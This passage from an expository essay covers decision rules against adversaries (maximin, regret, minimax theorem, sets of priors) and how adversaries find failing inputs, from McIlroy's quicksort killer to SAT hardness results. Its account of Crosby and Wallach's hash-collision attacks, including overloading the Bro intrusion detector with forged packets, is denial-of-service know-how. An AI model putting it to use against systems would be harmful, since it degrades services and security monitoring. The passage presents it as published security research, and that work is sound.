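However, choosing by regret can reverse the ranking of two rules when a third is added, even if nobody takes the third. If a rule C is added that earns 120 in ordinary cases and loses 300 in rare ones, the largest regrets become 110 for A, 114 for B and 304 for C, so a user who can't randomise switches from B to A. Giocoli reports that critics saw this kind of reversal as a paradox. Savage replied that a group might sensibly reach a different compromise if some of its members liked the new option, but that doesn't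 help someone choosing alone.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between average-case and worst-case standards. The user decides how far the worst case may fall below the maximin result, then picks the rule within that limit that has the best average under a guessed prior. Suppose the user guesses that 1% of cases are rare ones and will accept a worst case of 0 instead of 4. The user can then use A one time in 26, which raises the average from 5.98 to 6.09. Using A half the time would raise it to 7.44 but lower the worst case to −48. These worst-case figures are expected payoffs in rare cases, and the user still loses 100 on any single rare case where they apply A.

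With these two rules the compromise is unattractive, because each extra unit of average payoff lowers the minimum payoff by about 36. A third rule with most of A's payoff on ordinary cases and much smaller losses would make it more attractive. Designers of algorithms with both average-case and worst-case guarantees look for such rules.

### The minimax theorem and least favourable priors

Worst-case standards seem to do without probabilities, but there is usually a prior under which an expected-utility maximiser could make the same choice. The reason is a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *a* be the probabilities with which the user picks each rule, *π* the probabilities with which an opponent picks each case, and *U(a, π)* the user's expected payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with finitely many rules and cases,

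max over *a* of min over *π* of *U(a, π)* = min over *π* of max over *a* of *U(a, π)*.

The left side is the highest payoff the user can guarantee. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the user to when the user responds as well as possible. Their common value, *V*, is the value of the game.

Wald treated a statistical decision as a game of this kind, in which Nature picks the true state of the world and the experimenter picks a decision rule. Nature's mixture *π* is then a prior. The least favourable prior, *π**, is the one under which the best available rule has the lowest average payoff, which is *V*. The maximin rule earns at least *V* in every case, so it averages at least *V* under *π**. No rule can average more than *V* under *π**, so the maximin rule averages exactly *V* and is a best reply to *π**. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses the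 same pair of inequalities to show that a minimax-regret strategy for collecting data is optimal under a particular symmetric prior.

In the two-rule example, the least favourable prior for maximin makes every case rare, and *V* is 4. For regret, it makes 1/27 of cases (3.7%) rare, which is the break-even point, because average regret is greatest when the user has no reason to prefer either rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains why the argument covers both standards. Regret is the best payoff possible in a state minus the user's payoff. The user's choice does not affect the best payoff possible, so under any fixed prior, minimising expected regret and maximising expected utility lead to the same choice.

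But a least favourable prior doesn't always identify the maximin rule. When rare cases have probability 1/27, A and B are equally good, so always using A is also a best reply, even though its largest regret is 104.

*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the finite version of the theorem fails without randomised procedures. In the regret figures, a user who can't randomise cannot get the largest regret below 4, but no prior can force an average regret above 3.85. The equality can also fail when there are infinitely many possible states. In a game where each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, neither player has a mixture that guarantees anything, because the other can always name a number high enough to win almost every time. Wald extended the theorem to many infinite problems by adding assumptions. Computer scientists use the finite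 version, under the name Yao's principle, to prove limits on randomised algorithms.

Wald also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any rule that is not optimal for some prior (or for the limit of a sequence of priors) is worse than one that is, meaning that the other rule does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. In such problems, a sensible user of a worst-case standard ends up with a rule that some Bayesian (someone who maximises expected utility under a prior) could also have chosen, though the two arrive at the prior differently.

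The prior that a worst-case standard implies can be hard to believe. Suppose a pollster asks 10,000 people a yes-or-no question to estimate the share of the population who would say yes, under squared-error loss. The minimax estimate adds 50 imaginary yeses and 50 imaginary noes to the sample. Its expected loss is the same whatever the true share is. That loss is about 2% lower than the expected loss from using the sample share if the true share is 50%, but 2.7 times as high if the true share is 10%. The sample share does better whenever the true share is below about 43% or above about 57%. The least favourable prior here is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and few pollsters would hold that prior for a question they knew nothing about.

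### When nature is an opponent

In comparing the experimenter's problem to a game, Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, but that it was perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen. A pollster or an engineer imagines an opponent only as a precaution. The population's opinions, for example, don't depend on how the pollster plans to estimate them.

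When someone selects the cases, the opponent in Wald's game is real, but the game describes that person accurately only if they gain whatever the user loses, can produce any case in the table, and know enough to find the bad ones. A saboteur may come close to meeting these conditions. A spammer wants to sell something rather than do the most damage, so the message that is worst for the user may not be the one that is best for the spammer. When the two differ, planning for the worst case protects the user from attacks that nobody would bother to make.

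*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes minimax as assuming that Nature picks the worst outcome after seeing the user's action, and objects that this treats every situation with extreme pessimism. The objection is fair when the outcome depends on something like the weather. But some adversaries see the rule before they pick a case, and against them the assumption may be correct.

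### The charge that maximin ignores probabilities

The best-known attack on maximin is by the economist John Harsanyi. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin, and so would judge a society by how its worst-off member fared. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that nobody could live by such a rule. Suppose someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Maximin would also forbid ever crossing a street, because a car could kill the person crossing.

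The same objection applies to the choice between A and B. Maximin would still select B even if rare cases had a probability of one in a billion and A earned a million in every ordinary case. Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when its choice has nearly the highest expected utility.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that had no basis in evidence. Harsanyi answered that people can't avoid using them. When someone chooses between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they think the chance of a win is at least a half or at most a half. He argued that a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

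This claim is too strong for a single choice. Someone who picks B over A is only acting as if rare cases had a probability of at least 3.7%, which might be sensible. The claim better fits someone who would pick B whatever the payoffs were. If A earned a million in ordinary cases, preferring B would make sense only if rare cases had a probability above about 99.99%.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls modelled autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi modelled an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This argument may defend Rawls's account of justice, but it doesn't justify using maximin to choose a job or a spam filter. Savage had hoped that minimax would give statistics a general method, but by 1961 he was calling it "an acknowledged failure".

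### When the probabilities depend on the rule

Harsanyi's traveller faces the same risk of a crash whatever policy they adopt about flying. But an adversary can choose different cases for different rules, and using the same value of *p* for both rules is then a mistake.

Suppose 1% of cases are initially rare. An adversary gains whatever the user loses and can turn up to one in eleven ordinary cases into rare ones, but it loses 20 for each case it turns. Under A, each turned case lowers the user's payoff by 110, so the adversary gains a net 90 and turns as many cases as it can. Rare cases rise to 10% of the total, and A's average payoff falls from 8.90 to −1. Under B, each turned case lowers the user's payoff by only 2, so the adversary turns none and B averages 5.98.

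A user who runs B and keeps accurate records will see that 1% of cases are rare and correctly calculate that A would earn 8.90 at that rate. But after switching to A, the user loses money. If the user goes back to B, the rare cases return to 1% and A looks better again. More data collected under B won't correct this, because the adversary does nothing while the user runs B.

Maximin avoids the trap by choosing B from the start. It doesn't need an estimate of how the adversary will respond, which is useful when the user has never run A and so has no data on the response. But it gets the right answer partly by luck. If turning a case cost the adversary 200, A would be safe and earn 8.90, but maximin would still choose B.

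A Bayesian can reach the same choice by using a separate probability for each rule, 10% under A and 1% under B. The user doesn't have to be sure the adversary exists. If the chance that it does is *r*, A is worth 8.90 − 9.90*r*, and B is better once *r* is above about 29%. If the adversary could turn every case instead of one in eleven, B would be better once *r* was above about 2.7%.

To do the Bayesian calculation, the user has to estimate what the adversary knows, what cases it can produce, what resources they take and what it gains from them, even though the rule may never have been used. The prior also has to give some weight to cases that have not yet happened, since the adversary may construct new ones. A user without good grounds for these estimates can still assign a value to *r*, but the choice between A and B may then depend on little more than a guess.

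Theorists disagree about how to form such beliefs. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored how game theory changes if players simply hold subjective probabilities about what their opponents will do. They rejected the field's standard solutions, which derive each player's strategy from the assumption that all players are rational. Harsanyi defended those solutions in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, arguing that ignoring them throws away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. So Harsanyi, the leading critic of maximin, thought that beliefs about an opponent should account for the opponent's reasoning. In a zero-sum game between players who expect each other to be rational, that reasoning leads back to maximin.

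### Sets of priors

A user who can't settle on a single prior may still be able to narrow the probabilities down to a range. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave a formal basis for choosing in this situation. The user has a set *C* of priors, calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in *C*, and ranks the options by the lowest result. This rule is equivalent to ordinary expected utility when *C* contains one prior and to maximin when *C* contains every possible distribution.

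Suppose the user thinks between 1% and 3% of cases are rare. A's lowest expected utility is 6.70 and B's is 5.94, so the user picks A. If the range is 1% to 5%, the figures are 4.50 for A and 5.90 for B, so the user picks B. Both rules do worst at the top of the range, so only the upper limit matters here, and the choice changes when that limit passes 3.7%. Unlike maximin, this standard lets the user ignore a disaster that is improbable enough under every prior in the set.

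Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the standard from conditions on a person's preferences, much as Savage had done for expected utility. They weakened one of the usual conditions, independence. In their version, mixing two options with a third is sure to preserve their order only if the third has the same result in every state. They also assumed uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, suppose a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. They may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, yet prefer to let a coin decide, because the coin makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever is in the urn. A person with a single prior who was indifferent between the two colours would also be indifferent to using the coin.

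*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same set of priors to separate choices the evidence settles from those it leaves open. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. When the range is 1% to 3%, A passes this test. When it is 1% to 5%, neither rule does, because A is better at the bottom of the range and B at the top. Choosing the rule with the higher minimum expected utility is then subjectively rational, so the user picks B.

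Taking the minimum over *C* amounts to facing an adversary who sees the rule and can then move the probabilities freely within *C* but not outside it. This is a reasonable model of an adversary with limited power, provided that the user sets the limits by what the adversary could do. In the earlier example, the records kept under B would support a narrow range around 1%, and a user who relied on them would pick A. If the range allowed for the adversary's ability to turn one case in eleven, it would extend to 10%, and the user would pick B.

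## How an adversary finds the inputs on which a rule fails

Users can reasonably hope that nobody will find a rule's bad cases only if the search is hard, and for many programs it is easy. Programmers have automated the search for two very common tools, sorting routines and hash tables. Theorists have also proved, under a widely believed assumption, that anyone with a copy of a fast program for a certain logic problem can efficiently generate inputs on which it gives wrong answers.

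### Bad pivots for quicksort

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, the pivot, and comparing every other item with it. It puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots are near the median, the lists shrink quickly, and the number of comparisons needed to sort *n* items grows roughly as *n* log *n*. If every pivot is one of the smallest items left, each round removes only an item or two, and the number of comparisons grows as *n*².

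McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, described a program that finds a bad order for almost any version of quicksort, without knowing how that version picks its pivots. A general-purpose sorting routine, such as `qsort` in the C language, never looks at the data itself. It calls a comparison function, supplied by the user, that reports which of two items is smaller. McIlroy supplied one that makes up the data as it goes along. Every item starts out undecided. When the function has to give an item a value, it picks one larger than all the values it has already given out. It follows three rules:

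- If both items have values, it compares the values.
- If only one item has a value, it reports that item as smaller.
- If neither has a value, it gives one to the item it suspects of being the pivot, or to the second item if the suspect isn't one of the two. It then reports the item with the value as smaller.

The suspected pivot is the undecided item that most recently went through a comparison without getting a value. The actual pivot takes part in every comparison of a round, so it soon becomes the suspected one and gets a value. All items still undecided then count as larger than the pivot and end up on the same side of it.

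Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, F, and the program always uses the first item as the pivot and compares it with the others from left to right. The adversary's first guess for the pivot is A.

| Round | List | Pivot | Values given | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F | A | A = 0 | 5 |
| 2 | B C D E F | B | C = 1, then B = 2 | 4 |
| 3 | D E F | D | E = 3, then D = 4 | 2 |

In round 1, A gets the value 0 at once, so it is smaller than every other item. At the end of the round, the suspect is F, the last undecided item passed to the function. Round 2 begins by comparing B with C. Neither is the suspect, so C gets the value 1 and B, which is still undecided, becomes the suspect. When the program compares B with D, B gets the value 2, and D, E and F all go on the larger side. Round 3 proceeds the same way and leaves F with the largest value, 5.

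The adversary has now constructed the list 0, 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. All its answers were true of this list, so the same program will make the same 11 comparisons if given the list as ordinary input. That is only slightly more than the average of about 10.3 for six items in random order. But the adversary forces about 250,000 comparisons for 1,000 items, compared with an average of 11,000, and about 250 billion for a million items, compared with 25 million.

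McIlroy tried the adversary on four real versions of `qsort`. The one in Digital Unix took the middle item as its pivot and needed *n*²/4 comparisons. The one in Irix took the median of three items, a common precaution, and needed no fewer. To find the median of three undecided items, the program compares them, which lets the adversary give values to two of them. One becomes the pivot and the other is smaller, so each round still removes only two items. Jon Bentley's version examined more items before choosing a pivot. It removed about six per round and needed 0.088*n*² comparisons, which is roughly a third as many but still grows with the square of *n*.

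Picking pivots at random does not stop this adversary, because it is adaptive. However, the list it leaves behind is bad only for the random choices made during that run. With a deterministic routine, the adversary can save the list and use it against everyone who runs the same software. (Introsort, a hybrid that switches to another sorting method when quicksort goes badly, avoids the *n*² growth.)

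The attack is also specific to the kind of algorithm it targets. When McIlroy used the same comparison function against insertion sort, a simpler method whose worst case is also proportional to *n*², it forced only *n* − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible.

### Colliding keys in hash tables

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them again quickly. A hash function turns each item into a number, which determines the bucket the item goes into. Items in the same bucket form a chain, which the program searches to check whether an item is already there. When the items spread evenly, the chains are short. If all *n* items land in one bucket, inserting them takes about *n*²/2 checks. This almost never happens by chance. With 1,000 buckets, the probability that ten random items all share one is 1 in 10²⁷.

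Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can make it happen on purpose. The attacker has to know the hash function, which must be deterministic, and be able to supply or predict what goes into the table. The program must also accept enough of the attacker's items for the slowdown to matter. (Universal hashing, which picks the hash function at random from a suitable family, removes the attacker's knowledge of it.)

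One attack on the programming language Perl used short strings that leave its hash function in the state it started from. Joining such strings in any order also leaves the state unchanged, so a few of them can be combined into many inputs that collide. A search of about half an hour on a 450 MHz processor found 46 eight-letter strings for one version of Perl. Joining them in threes gave 46³, or about 97,000, different inputs with the same hash value. Inserting 90,000 of these into a hash table took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours. Another version of Perl, with a different hash function, handled the same strings in under two seconds, but took 6,838 seconds on strings designed for its own hash function.

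In this example, the attacker did less work than the victim and could do it in advance. The attacker's advantage also grows with scale, because sending twice as many colliding strings makes the victim do four times as much work.

Crosby and Wallach then attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. To detect someone probing many ports, Bro recorded each combination of source address and destination port in a hash table. Its hash function combined the two with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ. Flipping the same digit in both numbers leaves the result unchanged. For example, 101 XOR 011 is 110, and so is 100 XOR 010. An attacker who can forge source addresses can therefore construct colliding packets without searching for them. An address and port together have 48 binary digits and the hash value has 32, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536,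 combinations of address and port share each hash value.

Bro could normally process about 1,200 packets a second on the test machine, but only 24 a second when they all collided. An attack at 16 kilobits a second, well below the capacity of a dial-up modem, was enough to overload it. Crosby and Wallach report that Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes, and they also give 71% as the average over a run of just under an hour. In this version of the attack, they first sent three-quarters of the colliding packets and then kept repeating the rest, which made Bro search more of the chain each time. Sending all the packets in turn at the same speed caused a 31% loss.

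The test configuration was simpler than a working installation. Bro was only looking for port scans, and the experimenters had shortened one of its time limits from five minutes to 30 seconds. Even random packets would have overloaded Bro at about 400 kilobits a second. Choosing the packets reduced the bandwidth an attacker needed by a factor of about 25. When Bro is overloaded it loses packets, and a lost packet could be part of a real intrusion.

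Other programs were less vulnerable. The web cache Squid took 14.6 minutes to load 143,000 colliding addresses, compared with 10.6 minutes for random ones. A server written by Daniel Bernstein stopped searching any chain after 100 entries, apparently because he had anticipated this kind of attack.

### Making an algorithm find its own errors

Each of these attacks exploits a particular design, and a programmer can stop it by changing the design. For some problems, though, every fast algorithm may be open to attack. The main result of this kind concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)" is satisfiable because it is true when *x* is true and *y* is false, but "*x* and not *x*" is not satisfiable.

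SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check a proof of any "yes" answer. A program is "fast" if the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the length of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. In SAT, the proof is an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true. SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast program can translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula. The class BPP contains the problems that some fast algorithm, which may toss coins, answers correctly with probability at least two-thirds on every input.

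A distribution over formulas is samplable if a fast program that tosses coins can draw formulas from it. Such distributions can model any plausible source of inputs, including industry, nature and an adversary with a computer. In *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved that if NP is not contained in BPP, then every fast algorithm for SAT has a samplable distribution on which it often errs.

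The proof is easiest to follow for a deterministic solver *S* that either finds a satisfying assignment or answers "don't know". It makes an error when it answers "don't know" to a satisfiable formula. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma’s paper*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Ask whether there is a satisfiable formula of length *n* to which *S* answers "don't know". This question is itself in NP. Given such a formula and an assignment that satisfies it, a fast program can check the assignment and then run *S* to see what it answers.
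2. Translate the question into a SAT formula, *φ*. Any assignment that satisfies *φ* describes a formula on which *S* fails.
3. Run *S* on *φ*.
4. If *S* answers "don't know", it has failed on *φ*, which is satisfiable whenever *S* makes an error at length *n*. If *S* finds a satisfying assignment, read off the formula that the assignment describes. *S* fails on that one.

The adversary gets an error either way. A stronger solver doesn't help the user, because it is also better at finding its own mistakes. The procedure fails only at input lengths where *S* makes no errors. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic algorithm solves SAT on every input, so the procedure succeeds at infinitely many lengths.

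The adversary has to do more work than the solver. Suppose *S* takes *n*² steps on a formula of length *n*. Then *φ* has to describe a computation of about *n*² steps. To find a formula of length 1,000 on which *S* errs, the adversary needs a *φ* of at least about a million symbols. *S* takes about 10¹² steps on that *φ*, compared with a million on the shorter formula. Theorists call this efficient because the adversary's time is still polynomial in *n*, but it takes much more computation than generating colliding packets.

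Nobody has proved that NP is not contained in BPP. Doing so would also prove P ≠ NP, which complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (3 December 2026). An algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long considered a warm-up for it, is no longer open. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November. If P = NP, some fast algorithm for SAT has no errors for an adversary to find.

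### How often the algorithm errs

An algorithm that answers only "yes" or "no" is harder to catch in an error, because it might err only by saying "yes" to unsatisfiable formulas, and there is no known way to give a short proof of unsatisfiability for every such formula. The question in step 1 might then fall outside NP.

Gutfreund and colleagues get around this by using the yes-or-no algorithm to search for an assignment. They run it on a formula, and if it returns "yes", they run it on the two shorter formulas produced by setting the first variable to false and to true. They pick one of these that gets a "yes" and repeat until every variable has a value. If the algorithm returns "yes" for a formula and "no" for both of the shorter ones, its answers are inconsistent, because a satisfiable formula must stay satisfiable under at least one of the two settings.

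For example, suppose an algorithm says "yes" to "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)". Making *x* false leaves "*y*", and making *x* true leaves "not *y*". If the algorithm says "no" to both, at least one of its three answers is wrong. With long formulas, an adversary may not know which answer is wrong, but it can send one of the three formulas at random, and the algorithm will err at least a third of the time.

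The guaranteed error rate is lower for algorithms that toss coins. If such an algorithm's more common answer to a formula is wrong, it errs on that formula at least half the time. If one of three formulas is like this, an adversary who picks among the three with equal probability can count on an error rate of about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Vereshchagin doubled this to about 1/3 by choosing among the three formulas more carefully. The adversary runs the algorithm many times on each formula to see how consistent its answers are. If the algorithm gives its more common answer to one formula less than two-thirds of the time, the adversary sends that formula, since the algorithm will err on it at least about a third of the time whichever answer is right. Otherwise, the adversary sends the less consistent formulas more often. Suppose the algorithm never varies its answer to two of the formulas and gives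 its usual answer to the third 70% of the time. If only its usual answer to the third is wrong, and the adversary picks evenly among the formulas, the algorithm errs only 23% of the time. Sending the third formula 56% of the time and the others 22% each gives an error rate of 39%, whichever of the three usual answers is wrong.

| Algorithm | Formulas the adversary sends | Error rate it can force |
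|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | All of length *n* | At least 1/6 |
| Randomised | All of length *n* | At least 3%, or nearly 1/24 with a more careful calculation |
| Randomised | Of length *n* or more | Nearly 1/6 by the original method, nearly 1/3 by Vereshchagin's |

The fixed-length figures are lower because the procedure may produce formulas of more than one length, and an adversary who uses only one length loses some of them. Guessing by coin toss gives an error rate of 1/2, and Vereshchagin left open whether an adversary can always force a rate that high. Adversaries can force a higher error rate on algorithms that have to find an assignment. Vereshchagin describes an earlier result of Gutfreund's in which the adversary sends satisfiable formulas and the algorithm fails on them with a probability as close to 1 as the adversary likes.

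These results all hold for infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily for every length. A given algorithm could make no errors over long ranges of lengths, so the results don't guarantee that an adversary can defeat a particular solver on formulas of a practical size.

### Who has to commit first

The distribution in the theorem depends on the algorithm, so if the user switches algorithms, the adversary has to construct a new distribution. This result is too weak for cryptography, which needs a single way of generating problems that defeats every fast algorithm, including those that an eavesdropper invents later.

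Impagliazzo's story of Grouse and Gauss illustrates the difference. In his imagined world of Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. If Grouse must first settle on a way of generating problems, Gauss can find a method that works for nearly all of them. The theorem does not rule this world out, because Gauss must settle on his method before the theorem gives Grouse an efficient way to find problems that defeat him.

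In the earlier game of naming the larger whole number, every number loses to some other number, but no number beats all the others. Similarly, every algorithm might have a distribution that defeats it even if no distribution defeats every algorithm.

Gutfreund and colleagues use the name Super-Heuristica for a world in which NP is hard in the worst case, but a single algorithm, fixed in advance, does well on every samplable distribution. They prove that this world is impossible. How well a heuristic for an NP-complete problem works therefore always depends on where its inputs come from, unless the heuristic, or an algorithm derived from it, solves the problem completely.

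They also show that Grouse, given slightly more than polynomial time, can sample from one fixed distribution on which every fast algorithm sometimes errs. The probability of error may shrink as the formulas get longer, but he can make it shrink as slowly as he likes. He needs the extra time because no single polynomial bounds the running times of all fast algorithms. This is no substitute for ordinary cryptography, which needs problems that take much less time to generate than to solve.

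Grouse also needs an answer to show the class, though an adversary who only wants a rule to fail doesn't. In Pessiland, another of Impagliazzo's worlds, it is easy to generate hard problems, but there is no efficient way to generate them together with their solutions. Grouse could give Gauss problems there that neither of them could solve. *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) reviews a related result that if some NP problem is hard on average at all sufficiently large lengths, then there is also a hard distribution that contains only problems with solutions. Grouse could then be sure that an answer exists, even if he can't find it.

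Impagliazzo thought that life in Heuristica might be much like life in a world where P = NP, because nature is presumably "not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems" just to cause trouble. But he also gave two reasons to doubt this, neither of which depends on an adversary.

Problems often come from the solutions to earlier problems. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose that solving each problem takes twice as long as reaching it. If the first takes time *T* to think up, it takes 2*T* to solve, so the second takes 3*T* to reach and another 6*T* to solve. Each problem takes three times as long to reach as the one before, so the eleventh takes about 59,000*T* to reach.

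The user may also be interested in unusual cases. A chip designer, for example, wants the smallest circuit that does a given job. An algorithm that correctly checks most circuits may still fail on the smallest ones, which are rare. The designer's own search for a good circuit would then select the cases where the algorithm fails, as in the extremal version of Goodhart's law.

### Attempts to rule out Heuristica

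Whether Heuristica is possible is one of the main open questions in complexity theory. Ruling it out requires proving that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, at least one is also hard on average under some fixed samplable distribution. An adversary could then prepare hard cases before knowing which algorithm the user will choose.

The obvious approach is a reduction, a procedure that would solve every instance of an NP-complete problem with the help of any program that does well on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that this almost certainly can't work if the procedure must choose in advance every input it gives the program, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, which most theorists consider very unlikely. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "is there" and "for every", such as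 the designer's question of whether there is a circuit of a given size that produces the right output for every input. The theorem about SAT avoids this obstacle because it starts from the description of one algorithm and builds a distribution for that algorithm.

Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, made progress by starting from a stronger assumption. In this paper, a problem is easy on average if some algorithm always solves it correctly and runs fast on average. Hirahara proved that some NP problem is hard on average if some problem in UP cannot be solved in 2^(*cn*/log *n*) steps in the worst case, however large the constant *c* is. UP is the part of NP in which every "yes" answer has exactly one proof. With *c* = 1, the bound is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of 1,000 bits, while an exhaustive search through all strings of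 that length would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The unusual bound arises because Hirahara's proof supposes that a fast-on-average algorithm exists and composes it with itself many times. If each layer squares the running time, then *k* layers raise *n* to the power 2ᵏ, and the total stays within 2^(*n*/log *n*) when the number of layers is a small enough constant times log *n*. Because the proof relies on the assumed algorithm being fast, it avoids the obstacle to ordinary reductions.

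He obtained a weaker conclusion for NP as a whole. If some NP problem takes more than about 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps, then no algorithm can solve every NP problem quickly on average while also letting the user quickly calculate a limit on its running time for each input. This excludes a version of Heuristica in which people know beforehand which problems to avoid, but not one in which they have to run the program to find out how long it takes.

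These assumptions could still be true despite a discovery in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes about 2^(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps. But Hirahara measures problems by the number of bits needed to write them down, and he had already pointed out that 3-SAT is too easy on this measure to support his assumption. The discovery also speeds up other NP problems, but even for those whose proofs take the least time to check, the new running time remains above 2^(*n*/log *n*), which is too slow to disprove his assumptions.

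In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the corresponding question for the polynomial hierarchy and proved that it is equivalent to a question about compressing data. Ruling out Heuristica for NP would also rule it out for the hierarchy, so ruling it out for the hierarchy is a necessary step.

The problem is to decide whether a program of at most a given size can print a given string within *t* steps, and it has two versions. In the standard version, an algorithm only has to distinguish strings that have such a program from those that no slightly longer program can print even with far more time, such as *t*² steps. In the mild version, the extra time is only a fixed polynomial in the string's length. For a 100-bit string and a *t* of one million, the standard version might compare a million steps with a trillion, while the mild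 version might compare a million with 1,010,000. The mild version is at least as hard because the algorithm has to classify strings that it can ignore in the standard version.

The programs may toss coins and call a solver for problems in the hierarchy. In this setting, Goldberg and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for the standard version exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and one for the mild version exists exactly when it is easy in the worst case. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore means proving that a fast algorithm for the standard version would guarantee one for the mild version.

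Researchers don't yet know whether an adversary can prepare one set of hard cases for every algorithm. They have shown that this can't be proved with methods that would work equally well if every computer had access to the same imaginary device for answering hard questions. Many standard proofs in the field use such methods. The result shows researchers what they need to prove.

### Heuristics that work in practice

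People solve large NP-complete problems every day. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that software can now often solve, or nearly solve, practical instances of SAT and of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities). He no longer treats NP-completeness as a reason to give up. By November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he was struggling to think of anything besides codebreaking that people could do if P = NP but couldn't already do by other means.

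Practical success of this kind doesn't mean we live in Heuristica, where secure cryptography would be impossible. In his 2024 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow suggested that theorists might need a new world, perhaps called Practica, to describe what people can solve in practice, but said he didn't know how to define it.

The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis shows how much theory and practice can differ. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicted that no version of it would ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use. These solvers' success on industrial formulas doesn't conflict with the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues. The theorem implies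 that bad distributions exist and that someone can sample from them, but an engineer checking a chip design has no reason to do so.

SAT researchers told Fortnow that the hard problems tend to be those that someone designed to be hard. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post added that small formulas that defeat SAT solvers are easy to write. The people who write solvers have little reason to fix this, because such formulas don't occur in industrial problems, and users avoid the troublesome patterns when they translate their own problems into formulas. Another commenter said that solvers also fail often in practice, but that people tend not to publish the failures. Solvers therefore have a good record partly because the people who write them and the people who pose the problems cooperate. A cipher designer, by contrast, looks for patterns that solvers can't handle.

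## When randomising helps against an adversary

Most of the attacks on software described above worked because the adversary could predict what the program would do. A user can try to prevent this by making some of the rule's choices at random. This can greatly reduce the worst-case loss, but only while the adversary has to pick each case without knowing the outcomes of the random choices that affect it.

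### Outcomes that react to the prediction

If a deterministic program predicts a sequence one bit at a time, an adversary with a copy can run it, read off the next prediction and make the next bit the opposite. The program is then wrong every time. The lecture notes *COS 511* (Schapire and Dudík, 2003) use this construction to prove a limit on deterministic learners. Mathematicians call it a diagonal argument, because the sequence differs from the first prediction at the first bit, from the second at the second bit, and so on. Improving the program doesn't help, since the adversary can copy the improved version. A program that tosses a fair coin for each prediction is wrong only half the time on average, provided the adversary sets each bit without seeing the toss.

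One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but over many days anyone can check whether a forecaster is calibrated. If so, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that any deterministic forecaster fails this test if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecasts are then off by at least 50 percentage points on average.

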